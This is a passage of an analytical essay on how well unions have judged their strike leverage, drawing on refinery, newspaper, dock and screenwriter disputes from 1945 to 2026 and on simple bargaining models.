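Researchers could ask union members and managers before a strike what share of output they expect to continue during it. Until someone does, the closest evidence comes from past strikes, including several at newspapers, where the unions' expectations can be compared with what happened.

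## Strikes in which unions overestimated their strength

American refinery workers struck often enough after 1945 to leave a record of how much production a strike could stop. *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines* (Priest 2018) tells the history of their unions on the Gulf Coast. Refineries were good places to strike. If workers shut an oilfield, companies could probably get crude elsewhere, but a large refinery processed oil from many fields, so closing it could quickly hurt profits. Shutting down and restarting a refinery was also slow and sometimes dangerous.

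| Strike | What happened to output | What happened to the workers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1945, industry-wide | Refineries shut, and President Truman authorised the Navy to seize them | 18 percent raise |
| 1952, one month | A third of national capacity shut | 15 percent raise |
| 1959, Standard Oil of Indiana, 191 days | Engineers, clerks and supervisors restarted several units | The company could assign work across craft lines |
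| 1961–62, Gulf Oil at Port Arthur, six weeks | 600 supervisors and technical staff ran part of the plant | Gulf got its terms, including contractors for much of the maintenance |
| 1962–63, Shell, nearly a year at Houston | Close to capacity within three months | Hundreds of jobs cut and looser job rules |

By the mid-1950s, refinery workers on the Gulf Coast earned far more than other workers in the region, and strikes had become almost routine. Roy Barnes, a union official at Shell, recalled that "there were two givens" whenever his local met the company: the union would give Shell a strike, and Shell would take it.

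Meanwhile, companies were installing remote and automatic controls, computers and better sensors, so workers had fewer gauges and valves to check by hand. Companies had been automating since the First World War, but Priest writes that managers weren't convinced they had too many operators until the late 1950s, when the results became dramatic enough. From 1958 they cut jobs and brought in contractors for major maintenance.

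### The Shell strike of 1962–63

On 19 August 1962, some 5,200 workers struck Shell's chemical plants and three big refineries east of the Rockies, at Wood River in Illinois, Norco in Louisiana and Deer Park near Houston. Shell's managers were surprised that the workers could coordinate a strike, because the workers belonged to very different unions. Thirteen craft unions represented the workers at Wood River, an independent union represented those at Norco, and the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW) represented those at Deer Park.

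The main issue was job security. Shell had started laying people off in 1961, and it wanted to combine jobs and use more contractors. Four days into the strike, Shell (1962) printed a letter from its president, Monroe Spaght, in the Houston refinery's staff newsletter. He listed the unions' demands, which included a ban on contractors doing any work that employees could do, whatever the cost. He wrote that Shell wouldn't agree to these demands because they would seriously impair its ability to operate efficiently.

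Shell then announced that it would return all three refineries to full production. Supervisors, researchers, accountants and secretaries took safety training and worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and at first some slept in the plants. They had a lot to learn. According to the same newsletter, one welding foreman tried to ground his machine on every pipe and support in the unit before he noticed he hadn't attached his cable. But Priest reports that within three months the refineries were running close to capacity with half the usual staff.

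The strikers gradually realised that they were losing. The Wood River unions settled first, for the 5 percent raise that unions at other plants had already won, and the Norco strikers settled two weeks later. The Houston strikers held out for another five and a half months. Shell used severance pay and early retirement to cut about 890 jobs at the three sites, and its new contracts gave it more freedom to reassign work. Priest concludes that the strike showed that the unions' threat to shut down plants was "hollow".

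The unions had done something difficult by getting three separate workforces to strike at once. But better coordination couldn't make up for a large fall in the harm their strikes could do.

### How far to trust Shell's output figures

Union officials suspected that Shell was exaggerating, and the newsletters allow a partial check. On 5 October, Shell told its Houston staff that Norco was at full capacity, about 120,000 barrels a day, and that Wood River was processing about 125,000. A month later, Shell gave Houston's official average for October as 130,338 barrels a day. It said the rate had since risen to between 135,000 and 140,000 because cold weather in the north had increased demand for fuel.

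These figures need some caution because Shell had good reason to sound cheerful when writing for people who were working very long weeks. The November newsletter doesn't include how much Houston processed before the strike, so its average can't be turned into a percentage of normal output. If the normal rate had been 160,000 barrels a day, for example, October's output would have been 81 percent of normal.

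Wood River's figure also looks low. Priest calls the refinery Shell's largest, yet it was processing less than Houston and hardly more than Norco. If "largest" refers to capacity, Wood River was probably still well below full production in October, and the officials' doubts were partly justified. But the plants were clearly still running, and the strikers needed them to stop.

Running a refinery with half the usual number of people was also less impressive than it sounds, because they could still supply the usual number of hours. Someone who works 12 hours a day, seven days a week, works 84 hours, a little over twice a normal 40-hour week. At first, then, the strike showed mainly that clerks and engineers could do the work, which automatic controls probably made easier, not that the work needed fewer hours.

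By November, it may have needed fewer. The newsletter invited engineers on plant duty to catch up on their technical reading after the 8-to-4 shift or before the 4-to-12 shift, so at least some people were back to eight hours a day. It also reported that the Houston chemical plant had set monthly production records for several products. A less visible drawback was that the engineers couldn't keep up with their own field while they were running the plant, which is why the reading file existed.

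Shell cut 890 jobs, equal to about 17 percent of the number of strikers, so it evidently still wanted most of the strikers back. Most of their jobs survived, even though the strike showed that they had little leverage.

### The warnings Shell's workers had

This wasn't a decline that nobody could see. Shell's workers could have learned from the 1959 and 1961–62 strikes that refineries could run partly without their usual operators. They could also see people leaving. Texas Monthly's *Labor Pains* says that Shell's Houston complex had grown to 3,000 workers and that layoffs starting in 1958 cut the number to 1,500 by 1963. (Priest dates Shell's layoffs from 1961, after four years of not replacing people who left.)

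Perhaps the unions thought that running part of a plant was very different from running all of it. Standard of Indiana had restarted only some units, and Gulf had run only part of one refinery. A union could reasonably have expected a strike at three refineries to stretch Shell's supervisors too thin. Or the unions may have understood the warnings and struck anyway. Priest writes that OCAW already sensed it was losing its ability to protect jobs. "We had hit a brick wall," said Johnny Garrison, a union officer at Houston, explaining why the changes had to stop.

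There doesn't seem to be a record of what the strikers expected on the day they walked out. Many probably hoped to win, since they realised only gradually that they were losing, but their officers may have been less confident. Garrison's remark comes from a 1999 interview, and people who have lost a strike may remember having more doubts than they had at the time.

Strikes still had some use after 1963. In 1969, more than 50,000 refinery workers struck for 38 days. The companies again ran their plants with supervisors and technical staff, but the union got the companies to stop making employees contribute to pension plans. Running a plant that way for weeks is expensive and tiring, and companies may make concessions to avoid it. But the union no longer had enough leverage to control how managers organised the work.

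### Refinery bargaining in 2026

The United Steelworkers, which now represents most unionised refinery workers, threatened a national strike in early 2026. Devdiscourse's *Union extends talks with Marathon, averting strike at refineries* reported that the union had turned down at least five proposals from Marathon, which was negotiating for 26 companies. The last proposal would have raised pay by 14 percent over four years. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Union agrees to US refineries contract averting nationwide strike* (2026) reported that the two sides then agreed on a 15 percent raise and a $2,500 bonus.

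The union's members work at refineries with about two-thirds of national capacity, so the companies had reason to take the threat seriously. But the agreement doesn't show whether the threat won most of the raise or only the last percentage point.

BP's refinery at Whiting, Indiana, departed from the national pattern. Bloomberg Law's *BP's Whiting Refinery USW Workers Authorize Potential Strike* (2026) reported that in February 98 percent of its union members authorised a strike. The union had more than 800 members there, but they were only about a quarter of the people who usually worked at the site.

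*Inside the nearly 5 month labor lockout at BP's Whiting refinery* (Ramirez-Franco, 2026) reports that 98 percent of union members voted against the company's final offer and that BP locked them out in March, before they called a strike. The union said the offer would have held back wages, cut jobs and expanded the use of AI. BP objected to that description and said most of what it wanted was already in place elsewhere. It also said that the union could have called a strike with only 24 hours' notice, and that this would have been unsafe.

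BP had prepared well before the vote. In Chemical Processing's *Union Leaders Criticize BP's Lockout of Over 800 Workers at Indiana Refinery*, a BP spokesman said the employees taking over had completed over 80,000 hours of training in the past year, and that he expected no effect on production. That is about 100 hours for each locked-out worker. By May, BP was running the plant with contract workers (BOE Report, 2026). Lost output would have been especially expensive then, because war in the Gulf had pushed up fuel prices. BP's decision to continue the lockout suggests it expected to lose little.

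The workers' fallback also got worse. In late November, while they were still locked out, an Indiana judge ruled in BP's favour in a dispute over unemployment benefits. Buganski (2026) reports in *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits* that nearly 700 of them might have to repay the benefits.

Two other refineries locked out workers in 2026. CBS News' *New Jersey oil refinery, locked-out union workers reach tentative deal* covers the lockout at the largest refinery on the East Coast. The other, at Marathon's Martinez plant in California, shows that a refinery can keep running with replacement workers but run badly. *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* (Gross, 2026) reports that the state fined Marathon for failing to train all the replacements properly, which the state said had exposed them to potentially deadly hazards.

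Workers choose when to strike and test how much the plant depends on them, but the employer chooses when to begin a lockout and will usually wait until it expects to do well. The Whiting lockout therefore suggests that BP thought it was strong, but it is much weaker evidence that the union thought itself strong. Members may have voted against the offer because they found it unacceptable rather than because they expected to win. AI was also part of the dispute, but BP relied on contractors and specially trained employees to keep the plant running.

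### Newspapers from the Washington Post to Wapping

Newspaper printers once had more leverage than refinery workers. Macintyre points out in *Wapping dispute 30 years on* that a car factory could make up for a strike with overtime, but a newspaper could not recover a lost day's edition. Some printers on Fleet Street, the London district that housed the national papers, were among the best-paid industrial workers in Britain.

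In the 1970s, some American publishers trained replacements before their printers went on strike. Rex Winsbury, who had planned electronic production at a Fleet Street paper, described two cases in the London Review of Books. A local newspaper in Virginia installed new typesetting equipment in a neighbouring building and taught managers and other non-union people to use it. When the printers struck over the change, the managers took the old machines to the dump, and the paper kept publishing without a break. In the 1975 strike at the Washington Post, the replacements had trained at a secret school in Oklahoma City. Helicopters landed them on the roof so they could avoid the pickets.

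Winsbury thought British unions should have learned from these defeats. They had also had a chance to avoid a fight in the mid-1970s, when a plan called the Programme for Action offered Fleet Street's printers voluntary retirement, better pensions, severance pay and retraining if they accepted the new technology. Winsbury had spent two years working on the new systems when his managing director told him union members had voted against the plan.

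Brenda Dean led SOGAT, one of the main print unions, during the Wapping dispute. At a seminar reported in History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011), she blamed the local union officers, known as Fathers of the Chapel, for stalling the programme. She said they saw it as a threat to their local power and believed they could carry on as they always had, because failing to get a day's paper out was so disruptive.

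This is unusually direct evidence of what union officers believed about their leverage. But Dean was speaking with hindsight, 25 years after Wapping, and as a national leader who had often been at odds with local officers. The officers' belief also seems to have been right at the time. Winsbury says the quality newspapers had privately discussed building a shared plant and fighting the unions if the programme failed, but couldn't cooperate well enough to do it.

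If these unions made a mistake, it was about how long their leverage would last. Suppose printers earn £5,000 a year more than they could elsewhere until a publisher learns to print without them. If there is a 5 percent chance of that at the end of each year, they can expect the extra pay to last 20 years and total £100,000. If the chance is 20 percent, they can expect five years and £25,000. They should reject a £40,000 severance deal in the first case and accept it in the second. They can work out from their pay how much they would lose each year, but not which case they are in.

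They turned out to have about ten years. A printer who retired in 1985 may have benefited from voting no, but a younger colleague probably didn't.

In 1979, during a year-long stoppage at The Times over new technology, the print unions prevented the paper from being printed even in Frankfurt. Anyone who remembered this in 1986 had recent evidence that no publisher could produce The Times without them. But in those seven years the government had changed the law, and publishers outside London had begun their own fights over technology, including three that broke out in 1985.

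Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, owned The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World, and had a new printing plant at Wapping in east London. For months it negotiated with the unions about the London Post, a new evening paper it supposedly planned to produce there. According to Tony Burke, another print union official at the seminar, the terms included a legally binding ban on strikes and instant dismissal for anyone who broke it. Burke and others thought the paper was a decoy to keep the unions talking while Murdoch prepared to move his existing papers.

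The union could see the plant but not the arrangements Murdoch was making to print and distribute papers from it. He recruited members of the electricians' union, the EETPU, to help run the presses, and hired TNT, a non-union trucking company, to distribute the papers so that rail workers couldn't block them. In December 1985, his lawyers advised that if he needed to get rid of his workforce, the cheapest way would be to dismiss people while they were on strike.

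On Friday 24 January 1986, the print unions called 5,500 workers out on strike. The Times missed its Saturday edition, but News International published Monday's paper from Wapping and dismissed the strikers. Journalists at Wapping typed their stories straight into the computer system, which made typesetters unnecessary. The company still needed the journalists, so it offered each of them £2,000 to move, and those at The Times voted three to one to go.

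Macintyre asked Ann Field, a long-serving print union official, how the unions had fallen into the trap. She said people hadn't thought the move would happen. Negotiators fall out from time to time, she said, but nobody expects one side "simply to demolish its negotiating partner". If she is right, the unions misjudged Murdoch's intentions at least as much as his machinery.

The unions may also have missed how much Murdoch had at stake. Winsbury explains that Murdoch was trying to buy six American television stations for $1.55 billion and that his London papers provided most of his profits. A long shutdown could have ruined the deal. A strike that stopped the papers would have been more damaging than ever, which gave Murdoch more reason to make sure the unions couldn't stop them.

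### Why employers hide their strength or exaggerate it

By Hicks's reasoning, an employer that could survive a strike should say so, because the union would then settle for less without striking. But the newspaper owners kept quiet while they prepared, because the printers could still stop the old presses. If a union discovers that its employer is still building a replacement plant, it can strike immediately and demand guaranteed jobs there, but the same strike may achieve nothing a month after the plant opens.

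Murdoch's company also had a reason to stay quiet once it was ready, because it stood to save money if the unions struck. If redundancy pay had averaged £10,000 a head, dismissing 5,500 people during a strike would have saved £55 million. Had the unions known how weak they were and told their members to keep working, dismissing those members would have cost the company much more. Winsbury quotes the general secretary of the National Graphical Association, the other main print union, as saying that "a management that wants a strike can usually get one".

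Shell, by contrast, announced its plan to restart the refineries and gave its staff figures in barrels. The strike had already begun, so secrecy couldn't prevent it, and strikers who believed the figures would be more likely to give up. Shell also wanted most of its workers back. An employer therefore has most reason to hide its preparations before a strike and to advertise them during one, unless it wants a strike.

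Employers don't always know their own strength in advance, either. Priest describes Standard of Indiana's use of engineers and clerks in 1959 as an experiment. After it worked, other oil companies took a harder line, but their unions could have learned the same thing from it. The idea that employers learn first therefore fits the newspaper strikes better than the refinery strikes.

A weak employer has the opposite temptation, which is to claim that it could manage without its workers. Suppose a successful strike would gain a union 100, but one against a well-prepared employer would cost it 50. If q is the chance that the employer is well prepared, the union should strike when:

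100 × (1 − q) > 50 × q

This is the case when q is below two-thirds. An employer's claim to be ready should change the union's estimate of q only if a badly prepared employer would be less likely to make it. Since a badly prepared employer can make the claim just as easily, a sensible union may ignore it even when it is true. The union officials who doubted Shell's output figures were reasonably allowing for this.

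Training replacements is stronger evidence than a press statement because it costs money. At $50 an hour, BP's 80,000 hours of training would have cost $4 million, a lot to spend on a bluff, though perhaps not too much for a large oil company. A union would also want to know whether BP had actually provided those hours and what the trainees had learned.

Companies that attribute layoffs to AI create a similar problem. A firm cutting jobs because sales are falling may prefer to credit AI, since that sounds more impressive to investors and may make the remaining staff feel replaceable. The number of layoffs attributed to AI therefore reflects companies' claims. It could overstate what AI can do, and it is little help in estimating how much output would survive a strike. A union that believes a bluff will underestimate its leverage, which is the opposite of the mistake that secrecy encourages.

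### The air traffic controllers

Unions can also overestimate their strength when automation plays no part. In the summer of 1981, about 95 percent of the US air traffic controllers who voted rejected a deal that their leaders had provisionally accepted. That August, about 13,000 controllers walked out, although federal law banned them from striking. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000 who hadn't.

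The controllers had good reason to think they were hard to replace, because training new ones took a long time and computers couldn't direct planes by themselves. But supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work could handle a reduced schedule, and the government was prepared to accept fewer flights for a long time. The controllers seem to have underestimated how far the government would go to avoid giving in.

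### Automation, law and other causes

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that technology gets too much of the blame for workers' general loss of bargaining power. In its view, the main causes since 1979 have been deliberate policies, such as failing to protect the right to organise and allowing long periods of high unemployment. Employers with too much power can use new technology to take a larger share of what a firm produces, but the institute sees the imbalance of power as the underlying problem. It points out that wages grew well in the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading quickly but unemployment was low.

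That argument concerns pay across the whole economy. Shell is a useful test of a narrower question, whether a particular refinery can run without its operators. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 restricted sympathy strikes and let companies classify more employees as supervisors, which took them out of the union. Shell later relied on these supervisors to run its plants. But the Act was five years old when the 1952 strike shut a third of national refining capacity and won a 15 percent raise, so the law alone can't explain why strikes had become so much weaker by 1962.

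Automation could well explain the rest, but so could other changes. The 1952 strike took place during the Korean War, when fuel was in great demand. By the late 1950s, the market had levelled off and profits were falling, so a lost day of production cost companies less and cutting labour costs mattered more. Companies also had time to reclassify employees and get better at running plants during strikes. There were too few strikes to separate these causes, and some of them worked together. Automatic controls, for example, would have been less useful in a strike if there weren't enough people outside the union to watch them.

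The causes of the unions' defeat at Wapping are even harder to separate. Computer typesetting eliminated the typesetters' task, but the papers still couldn't have come out without the electricians, the drivers, the journalists and people to run the presses. The law had also become much tougher on mass picketing and on action by workers at other companies. Winsbury considers these legal changes important but gives more weight to competition and the arrival of aggressive new owners. Dean emphasises that five unions were involved and couldn't agree.

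Margaret Thatcher's government was also sympathetic to Murdoch and had just defeated the miners after a year-long strike. A union that understood the technology perfectly could still have misjudged its position if it was wrong about any of these other factors.

### Whether losing a strike proves that the union was overconfident

When the seminar discussed whether the miners' defeat had made her hesitate, Dean said she had been aware of the difficulties, but the unions couldn't just do nothing. She called Murdoch's offer "utterly unacceptable" and said he had known it would be.

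It can make sense for a union to strike even when it will probably lose. Suppose accepting the employer's offer would leave a union with 20, winning a strike would give it 100, and losing would leave it with nothing. The union should strike if it has more than a 20 percent chance of winning. With a 25 percent chance, it would be right to strike but would lose three times out of four. Someone looking only at the result would call most of those strikes overconfident.

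The 1986 strike is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the vote on the Programme for Action. In the 1970s, the printers had a much better offer and could have traded some of their leverage for pensions, severance pay and retraining. According to Dean, local officers opposed the offer partly because they thought they didn't need to accept it. By 1986, their successors had no good offer to accept, whether or not they understood how weak they were. Shell's strikers were somewhere between these two cases. They were already losing jobs, but at least some seem to have believed they could stop the plants.

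Using famous defeats as examples makes unions look more overconfident than they are. If unions overestimated and underestimated their leverage equally often, those that overestimated it would ask for too much, and some would lose strikes that historians later wrote about. Those that underestimated it would accept poor offers without striking. Every mistake that led to a lost strike would then be an overestimate, even though unions had no overall bias.

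Successful strike threats are just as easy to forget. The 2026 national refinery agreement raised pay without a national strike, and historians will probably give it much less attention than the lockout at Whiting. A survey of what each side expects before a strike would therefore miss many of the unions that underrate themselves, unless it also covered contract negotiations that end without one.

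## How a decline can be seen in time

Some unions have bargained over automation while employers still needed their cooperation. Dockworkers on the American West Coast did so in 1960 and New York's newspaper printers in 1974. Both gave up control over new machinery in return for money and secure jobs, but the dockworkers acted much earlier.

### The West Coast dockworkers

From the late 1930s, members of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) largely controlled how they loaded ships. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes crews of eight doing work that usually needed two to four, so half the crew could drink coffee and play cards while the others worked. The men had struck repeatedly to stop employers from hoisting loads of more than 2,100 pounds.

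The union's leaders could also tell what machines would do without seeing anyone's secret plans, because they had already watched it happen on their own docks. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* reports that unloading a ship full of bagged sugar took 6,650 hours of labour. In 1942 sugar began to arrive loose, and conveyor belts cut the work to 1,000 hours.

In 1957 a union investigation concluded that the ILWU could probably negotiate a contract that fully accepted labour-saving machinery and still protected its members. Carlsson writes that the union's president, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues thought they could hold off the machines for only so long before a showdown. They had reason to avoid one, because other unions gave them little support and the government had spent years trying to deport Bridges.

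The two sides reached a deal in October 1960, set out in the ILWU's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960). Employers could change working methods, bring in machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. The union promised that its members would keep working during disputes, except over genuine health and safety problems. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund would pay for benefits such as early retirement and top up the wages of registered dockworkers if the changes, rather than a fall in trade, cut their hours.

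Carlsson estimates that the deal saved the industry about $200 million by 1966 and gave workers about $29 million. The $29 million equals the total due to go into the fund, so it probably leaves out the wage increases that workers also got. Even so, employers seem to have kept most of the savings.

The union was right that dockworkers would lose jobs but seems to have expected the losses too soon. Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and in 1966 the fund still held $13 million. The union paid most of it out in $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 dockworkers. Its next contract raised the lump sum for retiring from $7,920 to $13,000 but dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, shortly before containers would have made that guarantee valuable. Containers then carried only 3 percent of general cargo in the port of New York, but they would eventually cut the work of handling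 a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

In 1971 and 1972 the ILWU held the longest strike in West Coast history, partly over employers' use of permanent crews to run the container cranes. Carlsson says the final terms weren't much different from what employers had offered at the start.

### The New York newspaper printers

New York's printers waited until they had failed a test of strength. According to Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2021), their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, had a virtual veto over automation at the city's newspapers. In a 114-day dispute in 1962 and 1963, the union won strict limits on typesetting from punched tape and a share of the savings from it. On another occasion, according to Time's *Unions*, the New York Post gave up a typesetting computer because the union wanted half of the savings in wages.

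The printers had plenty of warning. Publishers in other cities had brought in new equipment after the Second World War and gone through bitter strikes over it. The New York Times first aimed to computerise its typesetting in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). Then in 1974 printers at the Daily News began a slowdown, and managers produced the paper without them. To Freeman, this showed how far automation had advanced and how divided the newspaper unions had become.

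After an 18-day lockout, the printers signed an eleven-year contract that let the News and the Times automate as much as they liked. The contract protected 1,785 people's jobs, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. They had jobs for life, six months' paid leave and a $2,500 bonus if they agreed to retire. *Cold Type* (Hochwald, 1988) adds that the printers gave up the right to strike or to support other unions' strikes.

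Publishers had reasons to offer printers lifetime jobs even though they had just managed without them. Bringing out one paper during a dispute is easier than replacing a whole system, and the Times kept using its old Linotype machines until July 1978, so it probably needed its printers' cooperation for most of those four years. The promise also got cheaper over time, because the papers didn't have to replace anyone who retired.

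The deal protected the printers employed in 1974 but not their union. Hochwald, who interviewed them over the following years, found people with secure jobs and too little to do. New computer jobs at the papers went to another union, the Newspaper Guild, and many related jobs elsewhere had no union. A merger with the Guild fell through in 1981, and the printers' union joined the telephone workers' union in 1986. London's printers, who rejected the Programme for Action at about the time of the 1974 deal, kept their leverage for another ten years and then lost both it and their jobs.

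### Dockworkers and screenwriters since 2023

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days. They went back once employers had agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, but a dispute over automation remained unsettled (Fortune, 2025). Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation.

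The union settled for less than that. A source told Fortune that the ports would get more freedom to introduce technology but would have to hire new workers when they did. Supply Chain Dive reports that employers must also involve the union much earlier in the process of buying software or equipment, and that the contract bans terminals and equipment that run without any human involvement. Nearly 99 percent of those voting approved the contract, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), and it runs until 30 September 2030.

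The union's president said the contract gave "full protections against automation," as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. The contract may protect jobs better than it protects the union's leverage. A crane that one person can supervise from an office isn't fully automated, and a port could hire extra people when it installed one. But during a strike, a manager could supervise the crane instead. The union could therefore have as many members in 2030 as it has now but much less power to stop a port.

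Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won some of the first contract terms on generative AI. Under two of these terms, described in the A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026), studios must tell writers about any use of AI in material they hand over, and can't force writers to use AI tools. The 2026 contract keeps these protections. According to a summary by the writers' union, the WGA (2026), studios must now also notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment for writers, but this doesn't give writers a right to be paid.

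About 90 percent of those voting approved the contract, but Screen Daily (2026) reports that only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. It also reports that the contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, and that the studios had wanted five.

The studios' preference is a clue to what they expect. If they thought writers would be much weaker in three years, they might want a short contract so that they could cut pay sooner. But a long contract delays the writers' next good chance to strike over AI. If the present terms let studios hire fewer writers, the studios may gain more from that delay than they lose by paying the agreed rates.

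### Why some unions acted in time

It helps if workers can see the machines, but Shell's refinery workers could see theirs and still lost. The dockworkers also had the example of bulk sugar, which showed them how the change would end. Today's dockworkers can look abroad. Fortune (2025) notes port operators' complaints that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore.

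Knowing an employer's plans can matter even more. In late 1961, New York's Transit Authority scheduled a test of a crewless subway train in the middle of contract talks. The transit workers' union threatened an immediate strike, and an arbitrator made the authority postpone the test. The union then won a two-year contract with no layoffs, and a motorman stayed on board during the trial. The train saved less money than expected, and the authority eventually dropped it. Rupert Murdoch's arrangements for Wapping were much easier to conceal than a train that had to be tested on a public line.

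Leaders also have to persuade their members. Labor Arts' *Debating Modernization and Mechanization Agreement* describes how the ILWU debated its deal at meetings all along the West Coast before signing. More than a third of voters still opposed it, and younger men were especially critical. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a dockworker, said that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited.

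Hoffer's objection may help explain why the deal passed. The deal paid the people who could vote on it, while much of the loss fell on people who would have become dockworkers later. The New York printers' deal had the same structure. A union may find it much harder to win approval for a deal that requires current members to give something up to preserve leverage for future ones.

A union can also foresee the loss of its leverage and still ask for too much. In July 1954, the American Safety Razor Company announced that it would move its Brooklyn factory, with 1,400 workers, to Virginia. It wanted normal production until at least the following May, and in August it agreed to severance, early retirement and relocation benefits in return. But the union thought it might still stop the move, so it kept campaigning and refused the company's demand to end the campaign before signing. Workers occupied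 the plant in October. The company withdrew its offer, moved the machinery out and took only 18 production workers with it. The union knew that its leverage would run out, but seems to have overestimated how much it had in the meantime.

Most unions don't prepare even as far ahead as the dockworkers, who started three years before their deal and well before containers took over. Freeman writes that when New York labour's bargaining power was at its peak in the late 1960s, most unionists saw no need for new kinds of protection. Unemployment in the city was down to 3.1 percent in 1969, and the unionists who did want such protection were generally facing an immediate crisis.

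### Measuring an industry's position

Researchers have tried to estimate how much damage workers could do based on their industry's position in the economy. Perrone (1983) did this for Italy in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*. He used the national statistics office's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other (*In Search of Worker Strategy*, New Politics).

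As a simplified example, suppose ports produce 5 units of output a day, factories that need imported parts produce 30, and builders who get half their materials from those factories produce 20. If the ports stop and nobody has stocks, the country loses the ports' 5, the factories' 30 and half of the builders' 20, for a total of 45 a day, or nine times what the ports produce.

This measures the damage if the port stops, but not whether a strike would stop it. If supervisors could keep nine-tenths of the port running, a strike would cost the country only about 4.5 a day. The input-output table would look the same whether or not they could, because the factories would still be buying the same services from the port. To estimate leverage, a researcher would also need to know how much of the port's output would continue during a strike.

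Input-output tables also record spending, so essential work that costs very little, such as gate security at a port, would hardly show up in them. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen were negotiating a new contract at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They make up about 2 percent of the ports' workers and control the terminal gates. Employers said that a strike by the watchmen would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026).

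The employers' figure could be too high, since a frightening estimate may put public pressure on the union to settle. Schuler (2026), in *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, reports that the trade groups appealed to both sides as the deadline approached on 20 November. Still, such warnings are among the few times employers publicly describe how much they depend on a particular group of workers.

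Perrone's measure had some relationship with wages but little with how often workers struck. This is roughly what we would expect if employers make concessions to well-placed workers before they strike, though a poor measure could give the same result. *The positional power of American labor, 1963-1977* (Wallace, Rubin and Griffin, 1989) applied the approach to the United States. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper presented in August 2026, extends it from industries to occupations by combining input-output tables with data on who works where. This should help with cases like the watchmen, but an occupation can still be too broad a category, because a guard at a port gate can cause far more disruption than one at a shopping centre.

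### Short stoppages, outages and the pandemic

Workers can test part of their strength without a full strike. Roar describes research by Adăscăliței and Guga on the Romanian carmaker Dacia, whose workers won faster wage growth than the country's other industrial workers. During negotiations, their union moved from protests to slowdowns and then to short, sudden stoppages, which showed managers that its threat of a longer strike was credible.

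A short stoppage mostly shows what happens in the first few days, so it can make workers' bargaining power look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a factory has ten days' worth of finished goods in its warehouse. It would lose no sales in a one-day strike, but twenty days' worth in a thirty-day strike. The union might conclude from the one-day strike that it had little power.

People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate workers' bargaining power. Shell took up to three months to get its refineries close to capacity after the 1962 walkout. A one-week strike that summer might have convinced both sides that the plants couldn't run without their operators.

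Sometimes an accident tests how much employers need their workers. In 2020 the pandemic kept millions of people away from their workplaces at once. It showed which workplaces could run with few people in the building, but many of the people who stayed away were still working from home. Demand also collapsed in some industries, and an airline that flew a tenth of its usual flights with a tenth of its staff hadn't shown that it could fly its full schedule without the rest. What was true of a workplace in 2020 may have changed if the employer has automated it since.

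Computer outages help answer a different question, which is how much people can do without the machines. Suppose a company's AI coding tool fails for a day and its programmers get only a fifth of their usual work done. That doesn't mean the tool could do the other four-fifths without them. If every change to the code needs both the tool and a person's approval, a strike by the programmers would stop all changes.

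A better accidental test would be a day when the machines are running but most of the staff are off work, such as a public holiday or the day of a snowstorm. The employer will usually have output figures for such days. The union may have to ask for them, or collect its own from the few members who were there.

### What a test costs

Employers also learn from a strike how much power a union has. When managers got the Daily News out during the 1974 slowdown, they and the printers learned at the same time that managers could do it. A union that suspects it is weak may therefore be better off not testing its strength in public.

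Suppose an employer isn't sure how strong a union is and offers a deal worth 60 to its members. A short strike would cost the members 5 and show how strong the union is. If the union proved strong, it could get terms worth 100, but if it proved weak, the employer would offer only 20. The union could also pay an engineer to find out privately whether it is strong, and strike only if it is.

| What the union does | If it is strong | If it is weak | Average if both are equally likely |
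|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Holds a short strike | 95 | 15 | 55 |
| Investigates privately first | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |

If the union is equally likely to be strong or weak, it does worse by striking than by accepting the offer of 60. It should strike only if it thinks the chance that it is strong is above about 56 percent. But a private investigation is worth up to 17.5 to the union, because it lets a weak union accept the 60 while the employer is still unsure. This advantage might not last, because the employer would start offering less if it realised that only weak unions accepted its offer.

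A successful test of bargaining power can also weaken a union, by giving the employer a reason to remove that power. For example, suppose an employer could spend $3 million on controls that would let it operate through a strike. It expects a strike to cost $10 million but sees only a 20 percent chance of one, so the controls would save it $2 million on average and aren't worth buying. If a short, successful strike convinces the employer that the chance of a longer one is 40 percent, the average saving rises to $4 million and it buys the controls.

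Employers' customers can react in the same way. In 1949, New York's brewery workers struck and won a shorter working week. Freeman reports that the strike gave big out-of-town brewers a chance to expand in the city, and that three of Brooklyn's seven breweries closed within two years. High costs and poor rail connections also contributed.

A union can limit this danger by getting restrictions on machinery as part of the settlement. The ILA did this after its three-day strike, so its employers can't respond with fully automated terminals before the contract ends in 2030, though they can use the time until then to plan.

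### Rules that make employers disclose their plans

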